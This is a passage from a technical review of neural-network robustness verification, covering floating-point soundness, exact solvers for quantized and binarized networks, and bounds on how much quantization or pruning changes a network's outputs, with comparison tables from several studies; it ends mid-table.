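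Rounding errors in either the verifier's calculations or the deployed network's can invalidate a proof. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV among the tools that account for neither.

In the 2026 competition report by Ladner and colleagues, PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness only on the CPU. Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2024) explain in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* that the tool rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. This keeps its calculations sound for the real-number network but doesn't by itself guarantee anything about the deployed program. Szász and colleagues proved that interval bounds of this kind contain the program's output if the verifier adds in the same order and with the same precision as the program, but not in general. The rounding also slows the analysis because it rules out the GPU, so users can switch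 it off.

ERAN, another verifier, also adds the network's own rounding errors to its bounds. Murray compared its GPU version, GPUPoly, with a new certifier that computes a separate limit on the rounding error and subtracts it from the margin. The table gives certified accuracy in percent, first assuming real arithmetic and then allowing for 32-bit rounding. The two tools use different distance measures, so the figures can be meaningfully compared only within each tool.

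| Network | Murray, real | Murray, 32-bit | GPUPoly, real | GPUPoly, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.4 | 95.2 | 97.1 | 90.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.5 | 78.5 | 49.4 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.0 | 17.0 | 41.3 | 0.02 |
| EMNIST (62 kinds of character) | 75.4 | 74.5 | 74.5 | 0 |

GPUPoly's allowance for rounding grows with every product it computes, and it uses up nearly the whole margin on three of these networks. Murray loses much less, except on CIFAR-10, where measuring the actual rounding error with a 64-bit run of the network recovers about half the loss. Neither tool lost any certificates to the allowance in 64-bit arithmetic, and neither certified anything in 16-bit floating point.

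One can also translate the network into C and check the code with a general program verifier that models each floating-point operation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports results for eight such tools on 912 problems. One of them, ESBMC, gave no wrong answers in its best configuration, but it solved only 162 problems and ran out of time or memory on the other 750.

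For inputs very close to a boundary, the right answer can depend on the software that runs the network. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small amount, so a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could both count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy the limits exactly, and the organisers run it in one fixed software version. A counterexample whose output misses the required condition by at most 0.0001 still earns points, but it no longer counts against a tool that returned a proof.

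Jia and Rinard suggest using quantization to avoid these difficulties. Integer addition is exact, so if no register overflows, the order of the additions doesn't change the result. The verifier and the device can then compute the same function, but the verifier has to analyse the integer network itself, including its rounding and clamping, instead of the real-valued original.

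## Exact verification of quantized and binarized networks

An exact verifier for a quantized network turns the robustness question into constraints. Some describe the integer arithmetic of every neuron, others keep the input within the allowed box, and one requires a wrong class to score at least as high as the correct one. A general-purpose solver then searches for values that satisfy all of them. Any solution contains a counterexample, and if the solver proves that none exists, the network is robust at that input.

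All verifiers in this section are sound and complete for the arithmetic they model. They encode the constraints as bit-vector formulas, integer inequalities or Boolean formulas.

### Bit-vector formulas

In a bit-vector formula, every number is a fixed-width row of bits, so the formula can reproduce the device's rounding, clamping and overflow exactly. The SMT solver Boolector first tries fast search heuristics. If they fail, it replaces every operation with a circuit of logic gates and passes the circuit to a SAT solver, a program that decides whether some choice of true and false values makes a formula true.

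For example, the weight 6 is 110 in binary, so multiplying an unknown input by 6 means adding two shifted copies of the input, with carries from each bit position to the next. A neuron connected to 784 pixels needs up to 784 of these multiplier circuits, plus adders to sum their outputs. The carries can make a high bit of the sum depend on almost every lower bit of every input, so it is hard for the solver to work out one part of the circuit at a time.

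Giacobbe and colleagues used this encoding in the experiment described earlier. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2021), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, start from the same encoding and shorten the formula. They first run interval bound propagation, then apply three simplifications:

- If a neuron's range shows that it never reaches a clamping limit, the formula leaves out that limit. A neuron whose sum is always negative becomes the constant 0.
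- Each sum gets only as many bits as its range requires. A sum of 784 products of 6-bit numbers needs 23 bits in general, but a sum that stays between −200 and 300 needs only 10.
- If two weights on the same input are related, the formula reuses the first product. Once it contains 3x, it gets 6x by shifting the bits of 3x one place to the left.

The test used a 6-bit MNIST network trained with quantization-aware training. The table shows the number of images for which each version reached a definite answer. The radius ε is measured in brightness steps out of 255, and Lingeling and CaDiCaL are the SAT solvers that Boolector uses.

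| ε | Pictures | Old encoding, Lingeling | Old encoding, CaDiCaL | Simplified, CaDiCaL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 63 | 92 | 99 |
| 2 | 99 | 0 | 20 | 94 |
| 3 | 96 | 0 | 2 | 71 |
| 4 | 97 | 0 | 1 | 54 |

The median time to settle a picture fell from 8,803 seconds with the old encoding and Lingeling to 5 seconds with the simplified encoding and CaDiCaL, a newer SAT solver. Changing only the solver cut the median to 2,798 seconds, so the simplifications account for a further factor of about 560. This probably understates their effect, because each median covers only the pictures that version settled, and the simplified version settled many harder ones.

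Nearly all of the improvement came from removing unnecessary clamps. With all three simplifications, the verifier settled 318 of the 391 pictures. It settled 315 without the shorter sums and 316 without the reuse of products, but only 88 without the removal of clamps. That is fewer than the 115 that the old encoding settled with CaDiCaL, so the other two simplifications may do harm on their own. Henzinger and colleagues suspect that these two tie variables together in ways that weaken Boolector's search heuristics.

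### Integer programming

*QVIP* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) replaced the circuits with linear inequalities over integers, which the optimizer Gurobi solves by branch and bound. Rounding and clamping are not linear, so QVIP handles them by giving each neuron one binary variable for every value it can output.

One neuron in their worked example computes z = (9x₁ − 20x₂)/16, rounds it to the nearest integer and clamps the result to the range 0 to 63. For the input (10, 2), z is 3.125 and the output y is 3. The encoding uses 64 variables v₀, …, v₆₃, each 0 or 1, and four constraints:

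- v₀ + v₁ + … + v₆₃ = 1
- y = 0·v₀ + 1·v₁ + … + 63·v₆₃
- z ≥ −M·v₀ + 0.5·v₁ + 1.5·v₂ + … + 62.5·v₆₃
- z < 0.5·v₀ + 1.5·v₁ + … + 62.5·v₆₂ + M·v₆₃

Exactly one of the variables v₀, …, v₆₃ equals 1. If v₃ = 1, the constraints force y = 3 and 2.5 ≤ z < 3.5, which implements the rounding rule. Because M is very large, v₀ covers every z below 0.5 and v₆₃ covers every z from 62.5 upwards, which implements the clamping rule.

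Interval bounds rule out values that a neuron cannot reach. If each input may change by up to 4, x₁ lies between 6 and 14, and x₂ lies between 0 and 6 because inputs cannot be negative. Then z lies between −4.125 and 7.875, so y is between 0 and 8 and the neuron needs only 9 binary variables.

Zhang and colleagues compared QVIP with the verifier of Henzinger and colleagues on 6-bit MNIST networks. Both tools ran on a single thread, with a limit of two hours per image.

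| Neurons in hidden layers | ε | Pictures | Settled by bit-vector solver | Settled by QVIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 99 | 100% | 100% |
| 64 | 4 | 97 | 54.6% | 100% |
| 100 | 1 | 98 | 83.7% | 100% |
| 100 | 4 | 99 | 0% | 80.8% |
| 64 and 32 | 1 | 50 | 42% | 98% |
| 64 and 32 | 4 | 49 | 0% | 20.4% |

For the network with two hidden layers, the bit-vector solver took 20,383 seconds in total on the 21 images it solved, while QVIP took 11 seconds on the same images. QVIP's advantage was smaller on the network with 100 hidden neurons, where the solver took 3,074 seconds at ε = 1 and QVIP took 54.

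The two papers give different sizes for the MNIST network they share. Henzinger and colleagues describe hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, while Zhang and colleagues list only the layer of 64. The smaller size fits the results better, because the bit-vector solver settled every image on the shared network at ε = 1 but only 42% on a network that definitely had both layers. If the smaller size is correct, the bit-vector results in the previous table are for an easier network than Henzinger and colleagues describe.

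QVIP can also find the largest safe radius. Maximising the radius directly with Gurobi worked only on small networks, so QVIP starts at ε = 1, raises the radius in steps until it finds a counterexample, and then bisects. On networks with 64 hidden neurons, it finished within two hours for 68 of 100 images at 6 bits and 59 at 4 bits, in about 17 minutes on average. The average safe radius was 9 brightness steps at 6 bits and 5 at 4 bits. These averages leave out the images on which the search ran out of time, so they give only a rough comparison.

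### Verifying PyTorch's own arithmetic

QVIP and the bit-vector verifier assume that every scale factor is a power of two. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, allows any real scale factor and adds zero-points. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, encode that scheme. For 8-bit unsigned outputs, a quantized ReLU neuron computes

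q = clamp(round(z_y + (s_w · s_x / s_y) · Σ (w − z_w)(x − z_x) + b), z_y, 255),

where s and z are the scale factors and zero-points of the weights w, the inputs x and the output y. The lower limit is z_y because that integer represents zero.

Their verifier, EQV, represents the rounded value of a number a by an integer variable r with two constraints:

r − a ≤ 0.5 and a − r ≤ 0.5 − δ.

The tiny constant δ breaks ties, so exactly one integer r satisfies the rounding constraint. For a = 3.125, r must lie between about 2.625 and 3.625, so r = 3. Clamping uses one maximum and one minimum, each encoded with two binary variables. A neuron therefore needs four binary variables at any bit width, while QVIP may need 256 at 8 bits.

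EQV combines this encoding with two much faster methods. Bound propagation in the verifier Marabou proves easy cases and narrows the ranges for Gurobi, while an attack using straight-through gradients looks for counterexamples. For MNIST networks, the table shows the percentages of pictures that EQV proved robust, found a counterexample for, or left undecided, with a limit of 30 minutes per picture. The network misclassifies most of the remaining pictures even without perturbation.

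| Network | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| one hidden layer of 100 | 96 / 2 / 0 | 89 / 9 / 0 | 33 / 57 / 8 |
| two hidden layers of 100 | 95 / 2 / 3 | 79 / 5 / 16 | 7 / 59 / 34 |
| two hidden layers of 512 | 88 / 1 / 11 | 16 / 2 / 82 | 0 / 22 / 78 |
| small convolutional | 90 / 8 / 0 | 64 / 33 / 1 | 11 / 87 / 0 |

At small radii, most of the speedup comes from bound propagation. With a limit of five minutes per image and ε = 4, Gurobi alone timed out on 67 of 100 images for a network with two hidden layers of 256 units, and adding bound propagation reduced this to 11. At ε = 16 on the smallest network, bound propagation did not help (timeouts went from 57 to 60), but adding the gradient attack reduced them to 15. Running the solver on 20 threads improved efficiency by less than 10%.

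Huang and colleagues also ran QVIP on a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons. At ε = 8, QVIP ran out of time on all 100 pictures and EQV on only 2. They offer this comparison only for reference, because the tools need different quantization schemes and could not run on identical networks. Their caution seems justified, because in Zhang and colleagues' tests of QVIP on an 8-bit network with the same layers, it took 0.26 seconds per picture at ε = 4 and settled every picture up to ε = 20. Zhang and colleagues had trained that network to account for quantization, while Huang and colleagues used PyTorch's default static quantization. How a network is trained and quantized may matter as much as the choice of verifier.

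### Binarized networks as counting problems

In a binarized network, a neuron's multiplications disappear and the neuron only has to count. Take one with five inputs, each +1 or −1, that outputs +1 if

x₁ − x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − x₅ + 0.4 ≥ 0

and −1 otherwise. Each of the five terms is also +1 or −1. If k of them are +1, they add up to k − (5 − k) = 2k − 5. The condition becomes 2k − 4.6 ≥ 0, or k ≥ 2.3, and since k is a whole number, this means k ≥ 3. If bᵢ stands for the statement "xᵢ is +1", the neuron outputs +1 exactly when at least three of these five statements are true:

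b₁, not b₂, b₃, b₄, not b₅.

Any bias from −1 up to but not including 1 gives the same rule, so the real-valued constants and the rescaling constants can be removed from the problem without any approximation.

SAT solvers usually take a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of several statements to be true. "At least three of five" takes ten clauses, one for each group of three statements. The same approach for "at least 50 of 100" would take about 10²⁹. Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, avoid this with a running count. They add a variable r(i, j) that is true if at least j of the first i statements are true, with the rule

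r(i, j) is true exactly if r(i−1, j) is true, or statement i and r(i−1, j−1) are both true.

For the inputs (+1, +1, −1, +1, −1), the running count is 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, so r(5, 3) is true and the neuron outputs +1. The encoding adds 15 variables for this small neuron and 5,000 for the constraint "at least 50 of 100".

Narodytska and colleagues tested a network with one layer of 200 neurons and three of 100, plus the output layer. The formulas encoding it averaged 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses. With five minutes per picture, the SAT solver settled 180 of 200 MNIST pictures at ε = 1, in an average of 77 seconds. An integer-programming encoding of the same network settled 130. They also tried splitting the formula after the first layer. The solver uses one half to find possible outputs of that layer and the other to check whether they could lead to a wrong answer. Each failed check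 rules out a whole set of outputs. The split version was more than twice as fast on average over the pictures it settled, but it settled slightly fewer on MNIST, 171 at ε = 1.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, keep each counting rule whole instead of breaking it into clauses. Their solver, MiniSatCS, stores how many statements in each rule are true and how many are false. Suppose the five-input neuron must output −1, so at most two of its statements may be true. Once the solver sets b₁ and b₃ to true, it can immediately set the other three to false, which means x₂ = +1, x₄ = −1 and x₅ = +1. When choices lead to a contradiction, the solver records which of them caused it and never repeats that combination. On one convolutional MNIST network, MiniSatCS took 0.66 seconds per picture, while the ordinary solver MiniSat, using running counts,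 took 226 seconds.

### Training a binarized network for the solver

A faster solver was not enough for larger networks, so Jia and Rinard also changed the training. Their networks combine binarization with pruning by allowing each weight to be −1, 0 or +1. Removing the smallest weights leaves the convolutional layers fairly dense, so their method, BinMask, learns separately which weights to keep and spreads the zeros more evenly. On a small MNIST network, both methods removed just over 80% of the weights, but BinMask removed 91% of those in the first layer, compared with 16% when the smallest weights were removed. With BinMask, the average solving time on 40 images fell from 756 seconds to 0.002 seconds.

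On the larger network, BinMask alone left 65% of the MNIST images unresolved after an hour because the thresholds in the counting rules were too high. If a rule allows at most 3 true statements, the solver can determine the neuron's output as soon as it finds a fourth, but with a limit of 148 it has to fix far more variables first. A training penalty on high thresholds reduced their average from 148 to 2.7 and the average solving time from over 2,400 seconds to 0.005 seconds.

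The penalty has a price. It lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 98.9% to 96.3% on MNIST, and from 53.9% to 35.2% on CIFAR-10.

The table compares the resulting networks with real-valued networks of the same architecture, whose figures Jia and Rinard took from Xiao and colleagues. The times are averages per image and include the time to build the constraints.

| Data set and ε | Binarized, certified accuracy | Time | Real-valued, certified accuracy | Time |
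|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.7% | 0.11 s | 95.6% | 157 s |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.6% | 0.12 s | 59.6% | 204 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 30.5% | 0.18 s | 41.4% | 366 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 22.6% | 0.18 s | 19.8% | 422 s |

The difference in speed is clear, but Jia and Rinard are a little generous in calling the certified accuracy comparable in most cases. The binarized network leads on MNIST at ε = 0.3 because the real-valued verifier timed out on 24% of the images. A smaller real-valued network reached 80.7% certified accuracy at that radius, and another reached 45.9% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

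Some of that speed and robustness comes from how the networks round their input. They round MNIST pixels to multiples of 0.61, which leaves at most three brightness levels. A black pixel that rises from 0 to 0.3 still rounds to 0, so an attacker with ε = 0.3 cannot change the rounded black background, and every other pixel can take at most two levels. On CIFAR-10 the step is 0.064, so each colour value can also take at most two levels under an attack with ε = 8/255. The guarantee holds if the deployed network rounds its input the same way, but the solver has far fewer inputs to check than it would with all 256 brightness levels.

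### How the methods compare

The table lists the largest network in each study. The studies used different time limits and radii, so the last column shows what each method achieved but does not rank the methods.

| Verifier | Constraints | Bits | Largest network | Pictures settled on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henzinger and colleagues | bit-vectors | 6 | hidden layers of 64 and 32, as described | 81% over ε = 1 to 4 |
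| QVIP | integer inequalities | 4–10 | one hidden layer of 100 | 88–100% at ε = 4, depending on bits |
| EQV | integer inequalities | 8 | two hidden layers of 512 | 89% at ε = 4, 18% at ε = 8 |
| Narodytska and colleagues | clauses | 1 | hidden layers of 200, 100, 100 and 100 | 90% at ε = 1 |
| Jia and Rinard | counting rules | 1 | convolutional, 62,464 hidden neurons | 100% at ε = 8/255 |

A verification result is exact only for the rounding rule it assumes. Henzinger and colleagues drop the fraction after each sum, while QVIP and EQV round to the nearest integer. A sum of 7.875 therefore becomes 7 under the first rule and 8 under the second, so a proof for one kind of device may not hold for another. The integer-programming tools also depend on Gurobi, which uses floating-point arithmetic and tolerates tiny violations of its constraints. SAT solvers avoid this problem because they work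 only with true and false values.

Amir, Wu, Barrett and Katz extended Marabou to binarized networks in 2020, according to Zhang and colleagues. Marabou was built for real-valued ReLU networks, so the extension suits networks in which only some layers are binarized. Another exact method, BDD4BNN, uses binary decision diagrams, which can also count the inputs that a binarized network gets wrong.

*Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (2025) applies the program verifier ESBMC to a graph neural network, which computes a result for each node of a graph from the node's own features, its neighbours' features and a summary of the whole graph. The network in the paper's 8-bit test has one layer with five hidden values per node, which is very small even compared with the networks in the table above.

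### Why fewer bits do not make the problem easy

Removing bits from a fixed network shrinks the formula. Henzinger and colleagues cite an earlier finding that removing the lowest bit of every variable halved the solver's running time on average. But a network trained for fewer bits is a different network and can be much harder to verify. The next table shows QVIP's results on four MNIST networks with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, allowing two hours per picture.

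| Bits | Accuracy | Settled at ε = 2 | Settled at ε = 6 | Settled at ε = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96.9% | 100% | 26% | 75% |
| 6 | 97.1% | 96% | 4% | 30% |
| 8 | 97.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 97.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Verifying the 8-bit network at ε = 6 took half a second per picture on average, even though its neurons can take four times as many values as those of the 6-bit network. This is probably because the 8-bit and 10-bit networks were more robust. Zhang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues found that pictures are hardest to settle when ε is close to the largest safe radius. Well below that radius, simple bounds often give a proof, and well above it, counterexamples are easy to find. For many pictures, ε = 6 was probably close to the largest safe radius on the 6-bit network and well below it on the 8-bit one.

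Coarse rounding also makes bounds less useful. Suppose a neuron's sum lies between −0.01 and 0.01. If the neuron is a ReLU, the linear relaxation described earlier is off by at most 0.005, so the verifier can often avoid splitting the neuron. A binarized neuron with the same range outputs either −1 or +1, and even the tightest linear relaxation allows any value from −1 to +1 when the sum is 0. Narrowing the range doesn't help until it excludes zero, so the solver must try both values for such neurons.

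The same difficulty appears in milder form at 8 bits, where Huang and colleagues left more cases undecided on their quantized networks than on the real-valued originals. Complexity theory also gives a reason to expect this. Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard for a broad class of output conditions, while the standard real-valued problem is NP-complete.

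## Bounding the difference between a network and its compressed version

Exact verifiers for quantized networks are slow, and the fastest verifiers, such as α,β-CROWN, analyse only the real-valued original. An indirect proof, like the one for the two-input classifier in the first section, can still use the fast verifiers by combining the original's margin with a limit on how much compression changes the scores. The hard part is proving a limit small enough to be useful.

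### How robustness carries over

Suppose each class score differs by at most τ between the two networks for every input in the region. From one network to the other, the correct class's score can fall by at most τ and any other class's score can rise by at most τ, so the margin can fall by at most 2τ. If one network's margin stays above 2τ throughout the region, the other network's margin stays above zero, so the other network is robust there.

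If one network's margin is at least 1.3 and τ = 0.5, the other network's margin is at least 1.3 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the other network is robust. If τ = 0.7, the lower bound is 1.3 − 2 × 0.7 = −0.1, so the other network may or may not be robust.

The rule also applies to counterexamples. With τ = 0.5, if an input has a margin of −1.2 on one network, its margin on the other is at most −0.2, so both networks misclassify it. Counterexamples with margins just below zero are not guaranteed to transfer, and attacks that stop at the decision boundary mostly produce these.

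The factor of 2 can make the rule stricter than necessary. If compression raised every score by 0.7, then τ would be 0.7 and the rule would fail at a margin of 1.3, even though the margin had not changed. Bounding the change in the margin itself avoids this, as in the two-input example at the start, but requires a separate bound for every wrong class.

*Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the rule to certify an original network from its pruned version. An Ising solver is hardware that looks for the lowest-energy state of many linked two-state elements. Current machines have few of these elements, so a pruned network is easier to fit. The original network is robust if the pruned network's worst margin is above 2τ, and not robust if that margin is −2τ or lower.

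They also give a formula for τ:

τ ≤ Σ_l ‖W′_L‖ · … · ‖W′_(l+1)‖ · ‖W_l − W′_l‖ · H_(l−1)

Here W_l and W′_l are the weights of layer l before and after pruning, ‖W‖ is the largest sum of absolute weights into any one neuron, and H_(l−1) bounds the size of the values entering layer l. Each term multiplies the error that pruning causes in one layer by the most that the later layers could amplify it.

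If a single neuron with inputs between 0 and 1 has weights 0.83, −0.60, 0.07 and −0.12, removing the last two gives τ = 0.07 + 0.12 = 0.19. The output can actually change by at most 0.12, because the two removed terms have opposite signs. If three more layers follow, each with ‖W′‖ = 3, the formula multiplies 0.19 by 3³ = 27 and gives 5.13, so the rule would require a margin above 10. The experiments by Li and colleagues test other parts of their method, and this formula seems unlikely to certify much on a deep network after heavy pruning.

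### Following the difference through the layers

A better bound comes from following the difference itself from layer to layer. Let x_(k−1) and x′_(k−1) be the values that enter layer k in the original and in the compressed network, and let δ_(k−1) be their difference. Before the ReLU, the two layers compute

W_k x_(k−1) + b_k and W′_k x′_(k−1) + b′_k.

Replacing x′_(k−1) by x_(k−1) − δ_(k−1) and subtracting gives

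δ_k = (W_k − W′_k) x_(k−1) + W′_k δ_(k−1) + (b_k − b′_k).

The first term is the new error from this layer's altered weights, the second is the error from earlier layers, and the third is the change in the biases. If both neurons are positive throughout the region, the ReLU leaves the difference unchanged, and if both are negative throughout, it makes the difference zero. In all other cases, the difference ends up between zero and its previous value.

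Computing each network's output range separately and subtracting the ranges gives much looser bounds than analyzing the difference directly, because it does not account for both networks receiving the same input. Suppose a network multiplies its input x, which lies between 0 and 1, by a weight of 0.83, and quantization changes the weight to 0.75. The outputs range from 0 to 0.83 and from 0 to 0.75. Subtracting these ranges puts the difference anywhere between −0.75 and 0.83, because it allows x to be 1 in one network and 0 in the other. The actual difference is 0.08x, which lies between 0 and 0.08.

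*QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) credits this layer-by-layer approach to ReluDiff, a tool that Paulsen, Wang and Wang published in 2020. If the first bound is too loose, ReluDiff splits the input region into smaller ones and repeats the analysis on each. NeuroDiff, its successor from the same year, gets tighter bounds by using a linear relaxation instead of plain ranges for the difference after an unstable ReLU. Both tools need two networks of the same shape, and they can handle quantized weights but not quantized activations.

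### Adding the rounding of activations

QEBVerif covers networks in which both weights and activations are quantized. Over a given input region, an ordinary ReLU neuron is always on, always off, or on for some inputs and off for others. A quantized neuron has six cases, because its range can lie below, between or above the two clamping limits, or cross the lower limit, the upper limit or both. Comparing the two neurons involves 18 combinations, instead of the 9 for two ordinary ReLU neurons. QEBVerif has a rule for each combination and allows for a rounding error of up to half a quantization step in either direction at every hidden neuron.

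Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. The original computes

h₁ = ReLU(1.2·x₁ − 0.2·x₂), h₂ = ReLU(−0.7·x₁ + 0.8·x₂), output = 0.3·h₁ + 0.7·h₂.

With two fractional bits, the weights become 1.25, −0.25, −0.75, 0.75, 0.25 and 0.75, and the hidden values round to multiples of 0.25. The first input is an integer from 6 to 12, and the second is an integer from 3 to 9. The original network divides them by 15 and the quantized network divides them by 16, so the networks already differ slightly at the input.

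For the first hidden neuron, the quantized value minus the original one has three parts:

- The altered weights contribute between −0.010 and 0.030.
- The difference at the input contributes between −0.059 and −0.022.
- Rounding contributes between −0.125 and 0.125.

The total lies between −0.194 and 0.133, and most of that width comes from rounding. Repeating the calculation for the other neurons leads to a range for the output. This network is small enough that we can find its true error range by running all 49 possible inputs.

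| Method | Lowest difference | Highest difference |
|---|---|---|
| subtracting two separate ranges | −0.354 | 0.330 |
| QEBVerif, difference propagation | −0.245 | 0.118 |
| running all 49 inputs | −0.152 | 0.002 |

Difference propagation roughly halves the width of the range. It still overstates the largest error by more than half, because it assumes the worst rounding at every neuron, and these worst-case errors add up in deeper networks. QEBVerif therefore has a second, symbolic mode that keeps linear expressions in the inputs, much as CROWN does, so that some errors can cancel in later layers.

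If neither mode proves the desired limit, QEBVerif encodes both networks with a shared input and uses the optimizer Gurobi to search for an input on which they differ by at least the limit. Gurobi either finds such an input or proves that none exists, in which case the limit holds, so the method is complete. Adding the difference ranges of the hidden neurons as extra constraints makes the problem larger but helps on hard cases.

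Zhang and colleagues tested QEBVerif on networks with 310 to 4,890 neurons and 4 to 10 bits. Both modes of difference propagation were much more accurate than separate subtraction and proved many more limits without the solver. The bounds tightened as the number of bits rose.

For classifiers, QEBVerif bounds the error only in the score of the class that the original network predicts. This doesn't limit how far the other scores may rise, so the 2τ rule needs a separate bound for every class. The solver stage also seems less useful for proving robustness. It has to encode the original network as well as the full quantized one, so checking the quantized network's robustness directly is probably easier. The solver makes more sense for a developer who needs a guarantee about the size of the error itself.

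### Zonotopes

Debbas and colleagues developed a faster way to bound the error. It represents the possible values of a layer by a zonotope, in which each value is a centre plus multiples of shared noise symbols that range from −1 to 1. If one neuron equals 2 + e and another equals 1 + e, where e is a noise symbol, their difference is exactly 1. Their separate ranges, 1 to 3 and 0 to 2, would only bound the difference between −1 and 3.

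Multiplying by weights and adding biases keeps this form exactly. Rounding and clamping do not, so the method encloses them in a strip between two parallel lines:

slope · z + offset ± half-width,

where z is the neuron's input. The half-width becomes the coefficient of a new noise symbol. There are six cases, depending on where the range of z lies relative to the clamping limits.

Take a neuron whose input lies between −2 and 10.3, with outputs clamped to the range 0 to 15. The output is 0 for inputs below 0.5 and then climbs in steps to 10. The formulas for this case are:

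- slope = 10 / (10 + 2 − 0.5) = 0.870
- offset = (2 · 0.870 − 0.5 · 0.870) / 2 = 0.652
- half-width = (2 · 0.870 + 0.5 · 0.870) / 2 = 1.087

The upper line touches the staircase at −2, where the output is 0, and at 9.5, where it reaches 10. The lower line touches it just before 0.5, where the output is still 0. Debbas and colleagues prove that no narrower strip exists. Enclosing the rounding first and then the clamping would take two noise symbols and, for this neuron, widen the total allowance from 1.087 to about 1.42.

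The strip includes impossible outputs, such as negative ones. A second version of the method, the constrained zonotope, removes some of them by adding two inequalities per unstable neuron (here, the output must be at least 0 and at most 10). It then has to solve two linear programs for every output of the network.

Debbas and colleagues tested their bounds on ten networks from ACAS Xu, a family of small networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Each network has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 neurons and five outputs, one per possible manoeuvre. They quantized each network to 6, 8 and 10 bits and compared their bounds with those from QEBVerif's symbolic mode, without its solver stage. The table gives the average width of the error range, so lower is better.

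| Perturbation radius | Zonotope | Constrained zonotope | QEBVerif, symbolic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/256 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| 6/256 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| 13/256 | 175.0 | 111.9 | 74.0 |
| 19/256 | 512.2 | 326.5 | 194.4 |
| 26/256 | 1,108.4 | 705.6 | 435.0 |

The constrained zonotope is much better at small radii and clearly worse at large ones. Its speed advantage over QEBVerif also disappears as the radius grows. It took 0.09 seconds at the smallest radius, compared with 0.42 for QEBVerif, but both took about 0.7 seconds at the largest. The plain zonotope took at most 3 milliseconds.

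The reversal probably occurs because the zonotope method analyses the two networks separately and subtracts the results at the end. The subtraction cannot cancel the variation that the two outputs share, which matters little in a small region but loosens the bounds in a large one, where the outputs vary widely. The effect of bit width supports this explanation. At a radius of 19/256, the zonotope widths changed by less than 0.3% between 6 and 10 bits, while QEBVerif's bounds became tighter with more bits. Those zonotope widths therefore mostly measure how much each network's output varies across the region, rather than the effect of quantization.

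Debbas and colleagues also tried giving both networks the same noise symbols for the input, but this hardly changed the average width. They mention earlier work on differential zonotopes, which track the relationship between two networks through every layer. Extending that idea to rounding and clamping looks like the obvious next step.

The advantage at small radii also depends on the number of bits. At a radius of 6/256, the constrained zonotope's width was 5.1 with 6 bits, compared with 34.3 for QEBVerif. With 10 bits, QEBVerif was slightly better, with a width of 2.8 compared with 3.7. All 150 tests used regions around a single input point, so the ranking could be different around other points.

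An error range of width w must have one end at least w/2 from zero, so 2τ is at least w. Robustness can therefore transfer only if the original network's margin is greater than w, whether the width is 1.4 or 435. At the larger radii, a single pass of either method is unlikely to prove anything useful.

### Proving agreement for most inputs

Worst-case bounds are loose partly because they must cover every input. SimCert's definition of similarity requires only that the two networks agree within a tolerance on at least a given share of the input region. Li and colleagues, who developed SimCert, also made difference propagation work for networks with pruned neurons.

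Removing a neuron leaves the two networks with layers of different sizes, so one layer can't be subtracted directly from the other. SimCert replaces the missing neuron with a dummy neuron that always outputs 0. The difference at that position is then the original neuron's whole output, which passes to the next layer like any other error. The simplest form of this method assumes that the remaining weights are unchanged. Developers usually retrain a network after pruning it, which changes those weights, so the calculation must then include the term (W_k − W′_k) x_(k−1) again.

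Difference propagation ends with two linear functions of the input, one that never exceeds the true difference and one that never falls below it. SimCert treats the input as random, with each value drawn independently from its allowed range. It then calculates an upper bound on the probability that either function falls outside the tolerance.

An earlier tool, PROVEN, used Hoeffding's inequality for this kind of calculation. For a random quantity Z whose possible values span a range of length K, the inequality states that

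P(Z exceeds its mean by t or more) ≤ exp(−2t²/K²).

SimCert uses Bernstein's inequality instead, which also takes the variance σ² into account:

P(Z exceeds its mean by t or more) ≤ exp(−t² / (2σ² + 2Mt/3)),

where M is the largest possible distance from the mean. The difference between a network and its compressed version usually varies little, and a small variance makes this bound tighter.

In Li and colleagues' example, the input x is uniform between −1 and 1 and the tolerance is 0.5. The difference lies between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40. The table shows the probability that each line leaves the tolerance and the resulting share of inputs on which the networks must agree.

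| Calculation | Upper line above 0.5 | Lower line below −0.5 | Agreement, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.004 | 0.857 | 0.139 |
| Bernstein | 0.021 | 0.743 | 0.236 |
| exact | 0 | 0.222 | 0.778 |

In the exact calculation, the upper line never rises above 0.43, and the lower line drops below −0.5 only when x is less than −0.556, which happens for 2/9 of the inputs. Bernstein's inequality improves on Hoeffding's overall, but its guarantee is still less than a third as large as the one the two lines imply. For the upper line alone, Bernstein's inequality gives a weaker bound than Hoeffding's because the tolerance is far from the mean compared with the spread of the values.

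The exact probability is harder to compute with thousands of inputs, so a general inequality is more useful in that case. Li and colleagues tested SimCert on a CIFAR-10 network with five layers of 2,048 neurons, allowing 30 randomly chosen pixels to change. The table shows the largest radius at which each method could guarantee that the pruned network stayed within the tolerance.

| Pruning ratio | Tolerance | Every input (NeuroDiff) | 99.99% of inputs, Hoeffding | 99.99% of inputs, Bernstein |
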